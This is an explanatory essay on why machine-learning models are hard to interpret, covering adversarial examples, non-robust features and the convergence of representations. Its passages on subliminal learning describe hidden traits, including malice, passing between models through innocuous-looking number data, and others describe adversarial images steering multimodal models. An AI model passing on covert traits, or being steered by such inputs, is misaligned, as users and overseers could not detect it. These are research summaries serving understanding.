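# Black-box machine learning and the gap between learned patterns and human language

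## What a model learns and why people cannot read it

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples. A programmer who tried to write rules for recognizing a handwritten 7 would soon run into many exceptions. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects thousands of handwritten digits, labels each one with the digit it shows, and runs a general procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until a formula that uses them gives the right answer for most of the images. The fitted formula is the model. It can work very well even when nobody, including its builders, can explain in ordinary words how it gets from image to answer. Such a system is called a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between them.

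A model can be hard to understand even though anyone who has the file can print every number in it. Nothing in the fitting procedure requires those numbers to match the groupings that people have words for.

### Training

*Neural Networks Learning* (2018), a walk-through of an exercise from Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course, starts with 5,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each labelled with the correct digit. Every image is 20 by 20 pixels, which the computer receives as a list of 400 brightness values.

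The model is a neural network, a formula arranged in layers. The 400 brightness values enter at one end. In the middle stand 25 "hidden" units, hidden only in the sense that they are neither input nor output. Each one multiplies every brightness value by a number of its own, adds up the products together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₀x₄₀₀ + b), where g(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

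A large positive total comes out close to 1 and a large negative one close to 0. Ten output units, one for each digit, then process the 25 results in the same way, and the network's answer is the digit whose unit has the highest value. Training adjusts the multipliers and constants, which are called weights. The network has 25 × 401 + 10 × 26 = 10,285 weights, and only their values distinguish a network that reads digits from one that produces nonsense.

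Training starts from random weights, which the walk-through draws from between −0.12 and 0.12. The weights are random because if all 25 hidden units started out identical, every adjustment would change them identically, and the network would in effect have only one hidden unit.

The next step is to measure the error. For an image of a 5, the ideal output is 1 from the unit for 5 and 0 from the other nine. If the unit for 5 outputs p, it adds −log p to the error, which is about 1.20 when p is 0.3 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9. Each of the other units adds −log(1 − p), where p is its own output, so a confident wrong answer increases the error a lot. The total over the ten units, averaged over all the images, measures how badly the current weights perform.

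Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the error, which is how fast the error would change if that weight changed slightly and the others stayed the same. Each weight shifts a little in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats. *How Neural Networks See (Part 1)* (Guerzhoy and Zhang, 2018) describes this standard method, called gradient descent, which can use the whole training set or a small batch at each step. For a weight that links a hidden unit to an output unit, the slope is the output unit's value minus its target, all multiplied by the hidden unit's value. Suppose that on an image of a 5, the output unit for 3 has the value 0.6, its target is 0, and a hidden unit has the value 0.9. The slope is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the weight between them decreases. If the hidden unit's value were 0, the slope would be 0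 and the weight would not change, because the unit contributed nothing to the error. The same kind of calculation, carried back one layer, gives the slopes for the other 10,025 weights.

After 40 rounds, the network in the walk-through classified 94.80% of its training images correctly. A run of 200 rounds, without the first run's penalty on large weights, reached 100%. Even a network with a perfect training score can do worse on new images, because it may have fit the quirks of its training images, so practitioners hold some examples back for testing.

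During this cycle, no one specifies what a hidden unit should respond to. The error depends on the ten outputs and the recorded digits (plus, in some runs, the size of the weights), so it is the same whether or not a hidden unit matches something people have a name for.

### Activations, embeddings and the next piece of text

For each image, the 25 hidden units take 25 values. A list of values like this, which a model computes while processing one input, is called an activation. Weights stay fixed after training, but activations change with each input. A feature is a property of the input that the model uses, whether or not people have a word for it. Programmers sometimes choose the features, as in the spam filter below, where each feature is the presence of a word. In the digit network's hidden layer, training instead produced whatever features helped reduce the error.

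Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained through the same cycle of examples, error and adjustment, on a far larger scale. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token in its vocabulary with a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers are also weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them along with the model's other weights. To process text, the model looks up the embeddings of its tokens and passes them through many layers, each of which computes new activations. It then assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

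Nobody has to label the training text, because the next token in the document is the right answer. If the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" is cut off before its last word and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the error at that point is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. The adjustment raises the probability of "Paris" and lowers that of other tokens. If "Paris" had a probability of 0.8, the error would be about 0.22. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text.

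"Tuesday" and "Wednesday" occur among much the same words, so whatever helps a model predict the surroundings of one also helps with the other, and training tends to give them similar embeddings. The way a model encodes a whole set of items, including which of them lie near each other, is its representation of those items. This grouping looks familiar because people also group the days of the week. But only prediction error shaped it, and training can just as well produce a grouping that no dictionary records if it makes the next token easier to predict.

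Models are no longer trained only to predict the next token. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the international expert assessment of that name, describes the growing importance of "post-training", which refines a model for particular tasks after its initial training on data. Post-training changes what counts as a good output, but the result is still a large set of adjusted numbers.

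### Three kinds of opacity

People who complain that an algorithm is opaque may mean quite different obstacles. In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three of them, focusing on systems that sort and rank people and their affairs, such as credit scoring, loan and insurance qualification, fraud detection, search engines, and spam filters.

One obstacle to understanding a system is that the company or state that runs it may keep it secret, to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. Inspectors with a right of access could remove this obstacle, and some laws already require organisations to explain automated decisions. Another obstacle is technical illiteracy. Even when the code is public, most people cannot read it, though education or a hired expert can help.

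The remaining obstacle, which would stop both the inspector and the expert, is a mismatch between how machine learning and people handle information. Machine learning optimises many numbers at once, in a space with hundreds or millions of dimensions, whereas people reason with a few considerations at a time and want each of them to mean something. An expert with full access to the digit network can recompute any of its answers exactly and still be unable to give a reason for it. Secrecy and technical illiteracy can make this mismatch worse, but removing them would not eliminate it.

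The meaning of the labels people give a model, and of the outputs they get back, can also be unclear. Pierce, Sterckx and Van Biesen (2022), in *A riddle, wrapped in a mystery, inside an enigma*, call this a "semantic" black box and distinguish it from the "mathematical" one inside the system. Their cases come from intensive-care nephrology, the treatment of kidney disease in critically ill patients, where clinicians' terms for detection, diagnosis and prognosis already cause problems that automation makes worse. By contrast, everyone agrees what the label "5" means for a handwritten digit, so anything obscure about a digit recogniser lies between its input and its output.

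### The digit recogniser

Burrell took her two examples from Ng's course, and the digit exercise is one of them. (She gives the images as 8 by 8 pixels, where the walk-through has 20 by 20. The number of hidden units is 25 in both, and her argument does not turn on the size of the picture.)

Burrell found that no hidden unit in the digit-recognition network stands for a bar or a loop. People explaining how to tell a 9 from a 4 would describe parts like these, such as a closed loop at the top and a straight stroke down the side. They might therefore expect one hidden unit to respond to loops, another to respond to horizontal bars, and the output units to combine the results.

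Each hidden unit has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be drawn as a small picture showing where ink raises the unit's value and where ink lowers it. *Neural Networks Learning* includes these pictures and describes the units as rough detectors for "strokes and other patterns". This reading makes the units seem easier to understand, but I would not say it flatly contradicts the less optimistic view.

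Detecting "strokes and other patterns" is not the same as detecting a bar. A unit that responds to ink in one corner and also to blank paper in two unrelated places may have a stroke in its pattern without being a useful stroke detector. The more favorable reading also rests on looking at 25 small pictures. A proper test would show the network bars and loops on their own and record which units respond.

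Burrell also observes that training the network again on the same images produces different hidden units. The weights start at random values, and different starting values lead to different final weights that do the job about as well. According to *Neural Networks Learning*, accuracy varies by only about one percentage point between runs. So the task does not determine which features the network learns. Someone who spent a month describing hidden unit 12 well would have learned something about one run of the program, and might have to start again after the next.

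### The spam filter

Burrell's other example is a spam filter whose features are all words, so it looks as though it should be easy to read. *Programming Exercise 6*, the course handout, explains how the filter is built. The software puts each email into lower case, replaces every web address, number and dollar sign with a standard marker, and trims words to their stems, so that "discounted" and "discounting" both become "discount". It then checks the email against a list of 1,899 common words and records a 1 for each word that occurs and a 0 for each that does not. This discards word order and the number of times each word occurs. A support vector machine, a method for finding the widest possible gap between two classes, learns one weight per word from 4,000 emails. The filter classifies about 98.5% of 1,000 further emails correctly.

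To classify a message, the filter adds up the weights of the words in it. Positive weights count towards spam and negative ones against it. *Spam Classification* (2018), an independent re-run of the exercise, arrived at almost the same weights as Burrell:

| Word | Burrell | *Spam Classification* |
|---|---|---|
| our | 0.500810 | 0.500614 |
| click | 0.464474 | 0.465916 |
| visit | 0.369730 | 0.367710 |
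| will | 0.264766 | 0.269724 |
| Nigeria | −0.001861 | not listed |

The filter's error has a single lowest point, and training ends at or very near that point wherever it starts, so the filter lacks the instability of the digit network.

Now take a message from one colleague to another about a business trip: "Will our Nigeria visit click?" All five words have known weights, and the sum is

0.264766 + 0.500810 − 0.001861 + 0.369730 + 0.464474 = 1.597919

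These figures do not show whether the message would be classed as spam, because training also sets a constant that determines how high the sum must be, and Burrell does not give it. Nearly all of the sum comes from four ordinary words. "Our" alone weighs about 269 times as much as "Nigeria", which counts very slightly against the message being spam.

A person would instead judge an email by the story it tells. Many email users know the one in which a stranger, often writing from Nigeria, has a fortune to move abroad and needs help with the fees. They notice the unknown sender, the implausible sum and the request that will lead to a payment. To them, "Nigeria" is a warning sign in that story but not in a note about a business trip, and "our" is irrelevant in both. The filter cannot take the story into account, because each word adds a fixed amount whatever words surround it.

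When Burrell removed the mention of money and the word "please" from a message, the filter's verdict changed. It makes sense that removing the mention of money matters, since scams are about money, but nobody would decide that a letter is honest because it lacks the word "please". In the re-run, "dollar" has a weight of 0.323632 and the stem of "please" has a weight of 0.261169, so removing both lowers a message's score by 0.584801, more than "our" contributes.

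Burrell warns that the obvious remedy, publishing a short list of the words with the largest weights, may give false reassurance. The course handout, *Programming Exercise 6*, happens to illustrate her point. Its fifteen top words for spam include "our", "will", "most", the fragments "lo" and "ga", and "nbsp", a leftover of web-page formatting. The comment underneath mentions only "guarantee", "remove", "dollar" and "price", which a person would have guessed, and omits the word with the largest weight. The handout also works through a sample email asking about the cost of hosting a website. The email contains 45 of the model's 1,899 words, and only one of them, the marker for a dollar amount, is among the top fifteen. The weights of the other 44 also enter the sum, but the short list would not show them.

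The digit network is hard to read because its parts have no names. The spam filter's parts are all named, but it is still hard to read because a sum of 45 small numbers is not the kind of reason one person gives another.

Researchers disagree about how deep this gap goes. Some think learned patterns are foreign to human meaning, others that models and people converge on the same concepts as models improve, and others that people and machines will need new words for each other's concepts. Researchers also disagree about whether trusting a model requires people to be able to read it or only to have tested it well. These views differ on four questions that researchers can investigate empirically. Do models and people sort the world in the same way? Can people describe a model's internal states in sentences, for instance by using sparse autoencoders to split activations into simpler parts? Are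 language models' accounts of their own workings true? Do explanations help people follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong?

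## The view that learned patterns are foreign to human meaning

People who hold this view claim that models often work by using regularities that are real in the data but mean nothing to humans. If they are right, the hidden units of the digit network lack names because recognising digits never required units that people could name, and better training will not produce such units.

In a 2023 post for Communications of the ACM, Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, asked why people expect any unit in a dog classifier to stand for a wet nose, ears or fur. Hill pointed out that past Western societies explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, yet we would be astonished if a network came up with those four. People may also be wrong about which features they use themselves. Someone who claims to recognize dogs by their fur may be going by the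 gait or the tilt of the head. Hill concluded that a network is a white box, because its arithmetic is fully known, and that it looks mysterious only when people try to force its results into familiar concepts.

Her argument makes a mismatch unsurprising, but only experiments can show that one exists. The best-known experiments grew out of research on images that fool neural networks but rarely people.

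### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err. Training adjusts a network's weights, but the usual attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image's pixels by tiny amounts until the network gives a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes the standard cases. A model classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after changes that no person could see. Decals on a stop sign caused a model to classify it as a yield sign. A model identified a 40-year-old man in specially printed glasses as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

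Many adversarial images fooled networks other than the one they were made for, including networks of a different design, and often produced the same wrong label. Researchers had not expected this at first, and it is hard to explain if the weakness is an accident of one training run.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that adversarial attacks manipulate features that predict the label but that people cannot perceive. Networks trained on similar data learn similar features of this kind, so an image that fools one network tends to fool others.

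Their definitions are for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. They write a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry the image looks, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over images and their labels. A feature is robustly useful if it still goes along with the label after an adversary has altered every image in the most damaging way allowed:

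E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0, where δ ranges over the allowed changes Δ(x)

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test with some ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ, including zero.

Suppose two features are always +1 or −1, and each matches the label on 80% of images in each class. Each has a usefulness of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an allowed change can shift the first feature's value by at most 0.1, its usefulness under attack is still 0.5, so it is robust. If an allowed change can always flip the second feature's sign, an adversary can make it wrong on every image, and its usefulness under attack is −1. Ordinary training cannot distinguish the two features because they are equally useful on unaltered images.

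Human perception enters both formulas only through Δ(x), the set of allowed changes to an input, which researchers choose so that a person would not notice them. Strictly, then, a non-robust feature is one that an unnoticeable change can reverse. It is fair to infer that the feature also means nothing to people, since anyone who relied on it would presumably notice when it flipped.

### A training set that looks mislabelled

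Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images by building a training set in which only those features matched the labels. They started with a network trained in the normal way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, chose another class, such as cat, and computed a tiny change that made the network classify the photograph as a cat. They then labeled the altered photograph "cat", although a person would still see a dog.

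After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the result and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. They chose the new classes at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, which gave all photographs of one class the same wrong label. They repeated both versions on a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger photo collection.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images (reduced set) |
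|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. Visible features may account for a little of the 63.3%, because the alteration could have shifted them slightly toward the new label. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh, who found that this effect accounts for only a small amount of the accuracy.

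The 43.7% is the better evidence, although it looks less impressive. Under a fixed rule that labels every dog a cat, a network that learned from visible shapes would learn that dog shapes mean "cat" and then get the dogs in the test wrong, so visible features could only lower its score. The tested network still did more than four times as well as guessing, so it must have picked up something that people looking at the same photographs would not see.

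Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept only the features used by a network already made resistant to attack. Ordinary training on that set produced a network that resisted attacks fairly well. They also trained five network designs on the mislabelled photographs. The designs that learned most from the photographs were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network, as one would expect if they shared its non-robust features.

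They concluded that as long as a model relies on features like these, an explanation of its answers cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people. An explanation that mentions only ears and tails leaves out part of what produced the answer. Developers who want both would have to change the training so that the model relies on features people can perceive.

### Features, bugs or artefacts

The journal Distill published several replies to the paper in August 2019. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that do not carry over to other networks. A new network trained on them cannot learn to classify ordinary images. These examples result from faults in one classifier, so we can't learn anything about the data from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one source of the vulnerability. *Adversarial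 Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from Nakkiran's kind, which it calls "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) proposed candidates for the features. One is a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one, so all its predictive power comes from the part people could perceive. Ilyas and colleagues concede that this mixture fits the definition, but they point out that a network trained on their mislabelled photographs could not have learned to classify ordinary images from such mixtures.

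The debate had assumed that a pattern is either noise, which does not help on new data, or signal, which reflects the thing under study. Buckner added a third category, artefacts, which are useful for prediction but are produced by the instrument. You can use a lens flare in a photograph to locate the light source, but there was no flare in the scene. During a stay in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when he cycled through one particular forest on sunny days, probably because of the flickering light. The migraines perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but they were not part of it. Non-robust features could similarly be by-products of how networks process images.

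Buckner did not conclude that a feature is an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in a bird's plumage where most people see a uniformly dull surface. Those contrasts are real, and they matter to the birds. Buckner suggested finding out which design choices produce which features, and checking whether a feature turns up under very different learning methods and whether acting on it changes anything in the world. For example, if a network predicts how proteins fold from a pattern that no chemist understands, and chemists can produce a chosen fold by altering that pattern, the pattern is not an artefact.

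*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) provides a check of the second kind. It takes non-robust features from networks trained on labelled images and tests how useful they are to networks that learn without labels. They were much less useful there than natural features, which suggests that they are largely shortcuts specific to one way of training. The result with the mislabelled photographs still stands, but this finding weakens the claim that the features belong to the data regardless of the learner.

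There is also evidence that people notice these patterns more than the original examples suggest. Buckner reports an experiment by Zhou and Firestone (2019), who showed people nonsense images that networks classify confidently and asked which label a computer would choose. For most of the images, people guessed the machine's label more often than chance. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered pictures in ways that could fool people as well as networks, but only when people had very little time to look.

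Newer models are still vulnerable to such inputs. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used freely available image models to make small changes to photographs, then gave the photographs to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. They reported that over 90% of the attempts got the model to describe a picture chosen by the attacker. The changes worked better when they contained recognisable detail from that picture, so this attack relies less on meaningless patterns than the panda example did. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* shows that researchers were still working out why networks have this weakness in January 2026. Neither paper establishes how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

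### Confident answers from a few pixels

Adversarial examples are made by altering an image. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for meaningless evidence in unaltered photographs. Using networks trained on CIFAR-10, they blanked out pixels one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels were left, about 51 out of 1,024.

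The networks classified these remnants almost as well as whole photographs. ResNet18, for example, scored 94.76% on the remnants and 95.17% on full images, and on average it was slightly more confident with the remnants. When the researchers kept a random 5% of the pixels instead, accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. Four people shown remnants of 100 photographs averaged 19.2%, whereas people get about 94% on the full images. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a class but people see nothing relevant.

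To test whether the networks were merely overconfident about odd inputs, Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on remnants and tested them on remnants of photographs the networks had not seen. ResNet18 reached 94.96% accuracy. They concluded that the sparse patterns are valid statistical signals in the dataset. I think that is a little too strong, because a trained network had chosen which pixels to keep, and the choice itself may reveal the class. The comparison with people is also uneven, since the four participants saw no training examples. The experiment does show that a network can reach its normal accuracy on remnants that people can hardly classify.

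The remnants varied a lot between networks. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different starting weights, reached only 25.8% accuracy on the pixels that were enough for the first. So the same label has many different sets of clues, and which ones a network learns to use is more or less an accident, much as it was with the hidden units of the digit network.

On ImageNet the clues were sometimes easier to recognise, though still wrong. The pixels that sufficed for "pizza" were on the plate and the table, those for "giant panda" included bamboo, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky. People understand how bamboo goes with pandas, so overinterpretation partly means relying on bad evidence rather than on foreign concepts. In the World Economic Forum's *When AI tries to make sense of nonsense*, Carter blames the datasets, and the article suggests photographing objects against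 uninformative backgrounds.

Randomly dropping a fifth of the pixels during training and testing helped somewhat. The networks then needed more of each image to be confident, and one network's accuracy on corrupted photographs rose from 69.44% to 75.46%. Making a network more resistant to adversarial examples did not solve the problem, which suggests that the problem is at least partly separate from vulnerability to those examples.

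### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally assume that an X-ray does not reveal the patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks to predict it. They used the race patients reported as the label and treated race as a social category, distinct from genetic ancestry. Each of their three main collections of chest X-rays covered between 53,073 and 90,518 patients.

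They measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC. For the label "Black", this is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen Black patient higher than a randomly chosen patient who is not Black. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For this label, the networks' AUC was between 0.980 and 0.992 on new patients from the collection they had trained on, and between 0.955 and 0.983 on the other two collections.

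The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, recorded diagnoses at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together at most 0.65. Dimming the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density left the networks' AUC at 0.960 in one collection. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine texture, the networks still did well on images so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

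No single part of the image was responsible. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021), an earlier version of the study, divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square left the AUC for White patients at 0.90 or 0.91. Using only one square from the top row gave 0.87 or 0.88, while using only the bottom middle square gave 0.60.

The earlier version also describes a test in which the researchers froze the weights of a network trained only to detect disease, then trained a new final layer to predict race from its activations. The new layer reached 0.86 for Black patients, so the disease network had encoded information about race. The test does not show that the network used this information in its diagnoses, and Gichoya and colleagues state that they did not establish any new racial disparity in performance. *Drop the shortcuts*, however, reports that networks can use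 demographic features as shortcuts when they detect disease, and that this can produce unequal performance between groups.

If a diagnostic network did rely on race, a doctor checking its work against the same X-ray could not tell. That is a practical reason to care about patterns people cannot perceive. It is less certain that this pattern is foreign to human concepts, because the researchers failed to find the feature and later work suggests some ordinary candidates. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) points to the way the images were taken. Part of the signal would then be an artefact in Buckner's sense, and a technician could describe it. However, Gichoya and colleagues found that prediction held up in networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment.

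Results from other kinds of medical data are mixed. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos but predicted race much less well, and their limited success with race seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups. *Bias in vital signs?* reports an AUC of 0.74 for telling Black from White patients by vital signs alone. Doctors know what each of those measurements means, but the combination the model used was still unfamiliar, as with the words in the spam filter.

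### A preference hidden in numbers

Models can also put patterns into data that people cannot find there. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers. They threw away every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. Then they trained another copy, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

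The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers trained a student on numbers from a teacher that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure computer code, and they first removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for a student trained on numbers from a normal teacher.

This works only if teacher and student start from the same weights, or very similar ones. The teacher is the starting model plus a small change in its weights, and that change slightly affects everything it writes, including lists of numbers. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those slight effects most directly by making a similar change to its own weights, and the preference for owls comes along with it. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small step of training.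 If the teacher's weights have moved from the common starting point by Δ_T and the student's step is Δ_S, then

Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

Whatever the inputs, imitating the teacher never moves the student in a direction opposed to the teacher's change. The proof does not apply to a student with different starting weights, because the same change in the weights would have different effects.

The experiments mostly fit this account. Transfer generally failed between unrelated models but worked between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights. The researchers also tested networks that read handwritten digits. They gave the teacher a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained the student to copy only those outputs, on images of random noise. The student then recognised more than half of a set of real digits, though it had never trained on any.

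In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the transfer of preferences and traced it to a small number of tokens in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of the training mostly stopped the transfer, and small changes such as rewording the prompts usually did too.

The preference for owls is also foreign in a narrower sense than the non-robust features Ilyas and colleagues described, which carried over between networks of different designs. It is hidden from people and mostly from unrelated models too. It depends more on how one particular set of weights responds to the numbers than on the numbers themselves.

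### The octopus

With language, the argument is reversed. People write and understand text, but the claim is that a model trained on its patterns never learns what it means. Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, traces the dispute to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

Bender and Koller's argument depends on how they define "form", "meaning" and "language model". Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between a form and what the speaker wants to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language, such as the window when someone asks you to open it. A language model is any system trained only to predict strings of text.

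They then imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for long enough, it can predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

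Small talk goes well because A and B have exchanged thousands of similar messages. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. O can reply with general praise of the kind B has used before, but it cannot build the catapult or say what happened, since it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. A may still be satisfied with the reply, but only because A reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The deception fails because A now needs an answer about bears and sticks.

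Bender and Koller conclude from this that O never learned what the messages meant, and that more messages would not have helped, because O received only form. Meaning is a relation between form and something else, and nobody can learn a relation by observing only one side of it. A language model is in O's position, so it cannot learn meaning from its training text either.

The bear example now looks wrong as a prediction, because a current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could reply that chatbots have read a vast amount of advice about bears, so the request is not new to them. They could also reply that many chatbots now learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers as well as from text, so they fall outside the argument's definition of a language model. The second reply protects the argument, but the argument then covers fewer of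 the systems people use.

Most critics accept that O receives only form, but they reject the premise that meaning has to lie in a link between words and something outside language. On their account, much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and concepts, and text records those relations.

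## The view that models and people converge on the same concepts

On this view, a model improves by learning structure that exists in the world. People's concepts follow the same structure, so a good enough model should group things much as people do, even if nobody trains it to.

### Meaning from relations

The case for convergence rests partly on the relational account of meaning that critics set against the octopus argument. Philosophers call it conceptual-role theory, and the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill applied it to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). For instance, someone who grasps how "debt" relates to lending, promising and paying back understands the word, although there is no object to point at. "Unicorn" also has a meaning, even though unicorns don't exist.

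Bender and Koller used the octopus's input to infer what it could learn. For Piantadosi and Hill, a conceptual role consists of relations between a system's internal states, so researchers have to examine those relations to determine whether a model has a concept. The training data and training objective don't settle the question. However, the same pattern of relations might fit more than one set of things, so relations alone may not fix what a word refers to. Piantadosi and Hill's claim is compatible with this objection, because they claimed only that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning.

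### Natural abstractions

Two systems could each have a rich web of relations and share none of it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason to expect overlap in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He started from the observation that most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room who wants to predict its effects needs little beyond its temperature, pressure and volume. If X is the full state of the system, Y is something far away, and f(X) is a short summary of X, then

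P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X))

Once you know the summary, the remaining details hardly improve your prediction of Y. Wentworth hypothesizes that most systems have such summaries, that everyday human concepts are among them, and that a wide variety of minds and learning systems will find roughly the same ones.

The concepts a learner forms depend largely on what it can sense and what it needs to predict. The birds in Buckner's example have an extra colour receptor, so contrasts that most people's concepts leave out are useful to them. Even if the world has good short summaries, different learners could arrive at different ones.

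### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a related claim about neural networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and tested part of it. Quanta Magazine (2026) traces the paper's origins to early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, when researchers saw that larger networks with more data did better at many tasks but did not know why.

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows cast by events in the world. A network trained only on pictures and another trained only on text should therefore learn to encode the same events in similar ways.

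Huh and colleagues expected three pressures to push networks in this direction:

- **More tasks.** Many representations are good enough for one task, but fewer are good enough for a thousand tasks at once. As developers train models on broader data, fewer solutions remain.
- **More capacity.** If a best representation exists, two small networks may both be unable to express it and settle for different substitutes. Larger networks are more likely to reach it.
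- **Simplicity.** A large network could also fit the data in some needlessly complicated way of its own. In practice, training favours simple fits, and Huh and colleagues suggested that this preference grows stronger with size.

They summed up the expected result by adapting Tolstoy: "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way."

The first pressure suggests an answer to the work on non-robust features. A network that only sorts photographs into ten classes can rely on a fragile pattern, but that pattern may be useless for most other tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that special-purpose systems may keep such shortcuts. The answer is incomplete, though, because Ilyas and colleagues explained the spread of adversarial examples between networks by features the networks shared, which means models can converge on features that people do not see.

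### Why pictures and text might give the same result

For an idealised world, Huh and colleagues could derive convergence mathematically. The world is a series of separate events, and each kind of sensor turns every event into exactly one observation, so that no two events look alike and nothing is lost. The learner gets pairs of observations and has to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. It does this best when the similarity between its embeddings of a and b equals, up to a constant,

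log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. If thunder and lightning each make up 10% of observations, and the two form 4% of the nearby pairs, it is log(0.04 / 0.01), or about 1.39. For unrelated events it is 0. Since every event has exactly one picture and one description, the pictures co-occur as often as the descriptions do. Both learners therefore arrive at the same table of similarities.

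Real sensors lose information, so Huh and colleagues expect convergence only up to the information two sources share. They mention that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that words may never convey a total solar eclipse. A small test was consistent with this expectation. When they replaced short image captions with more detailed ones, the language models' representations moved closer to those of the vision models.

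The one-to-one assumption also drew a philosophical objection. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different sources share structure but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that representations cannot converge on the statistical reality Huh and colleagues describe, because that reality is not itself a representation. This objection challenges the inference from "models resemble each other" to "models have found what is really there", not the measurements of resemblance.

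Huh and colleagues examined how language models arrange about 20 colour words. They also arranged colours by how often they appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard colour space designed to reflect human perception. The language models had recovered this rough layout from text, without any visual input, as one would expect from conceptual-role theory.

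### Counting shared neighbours

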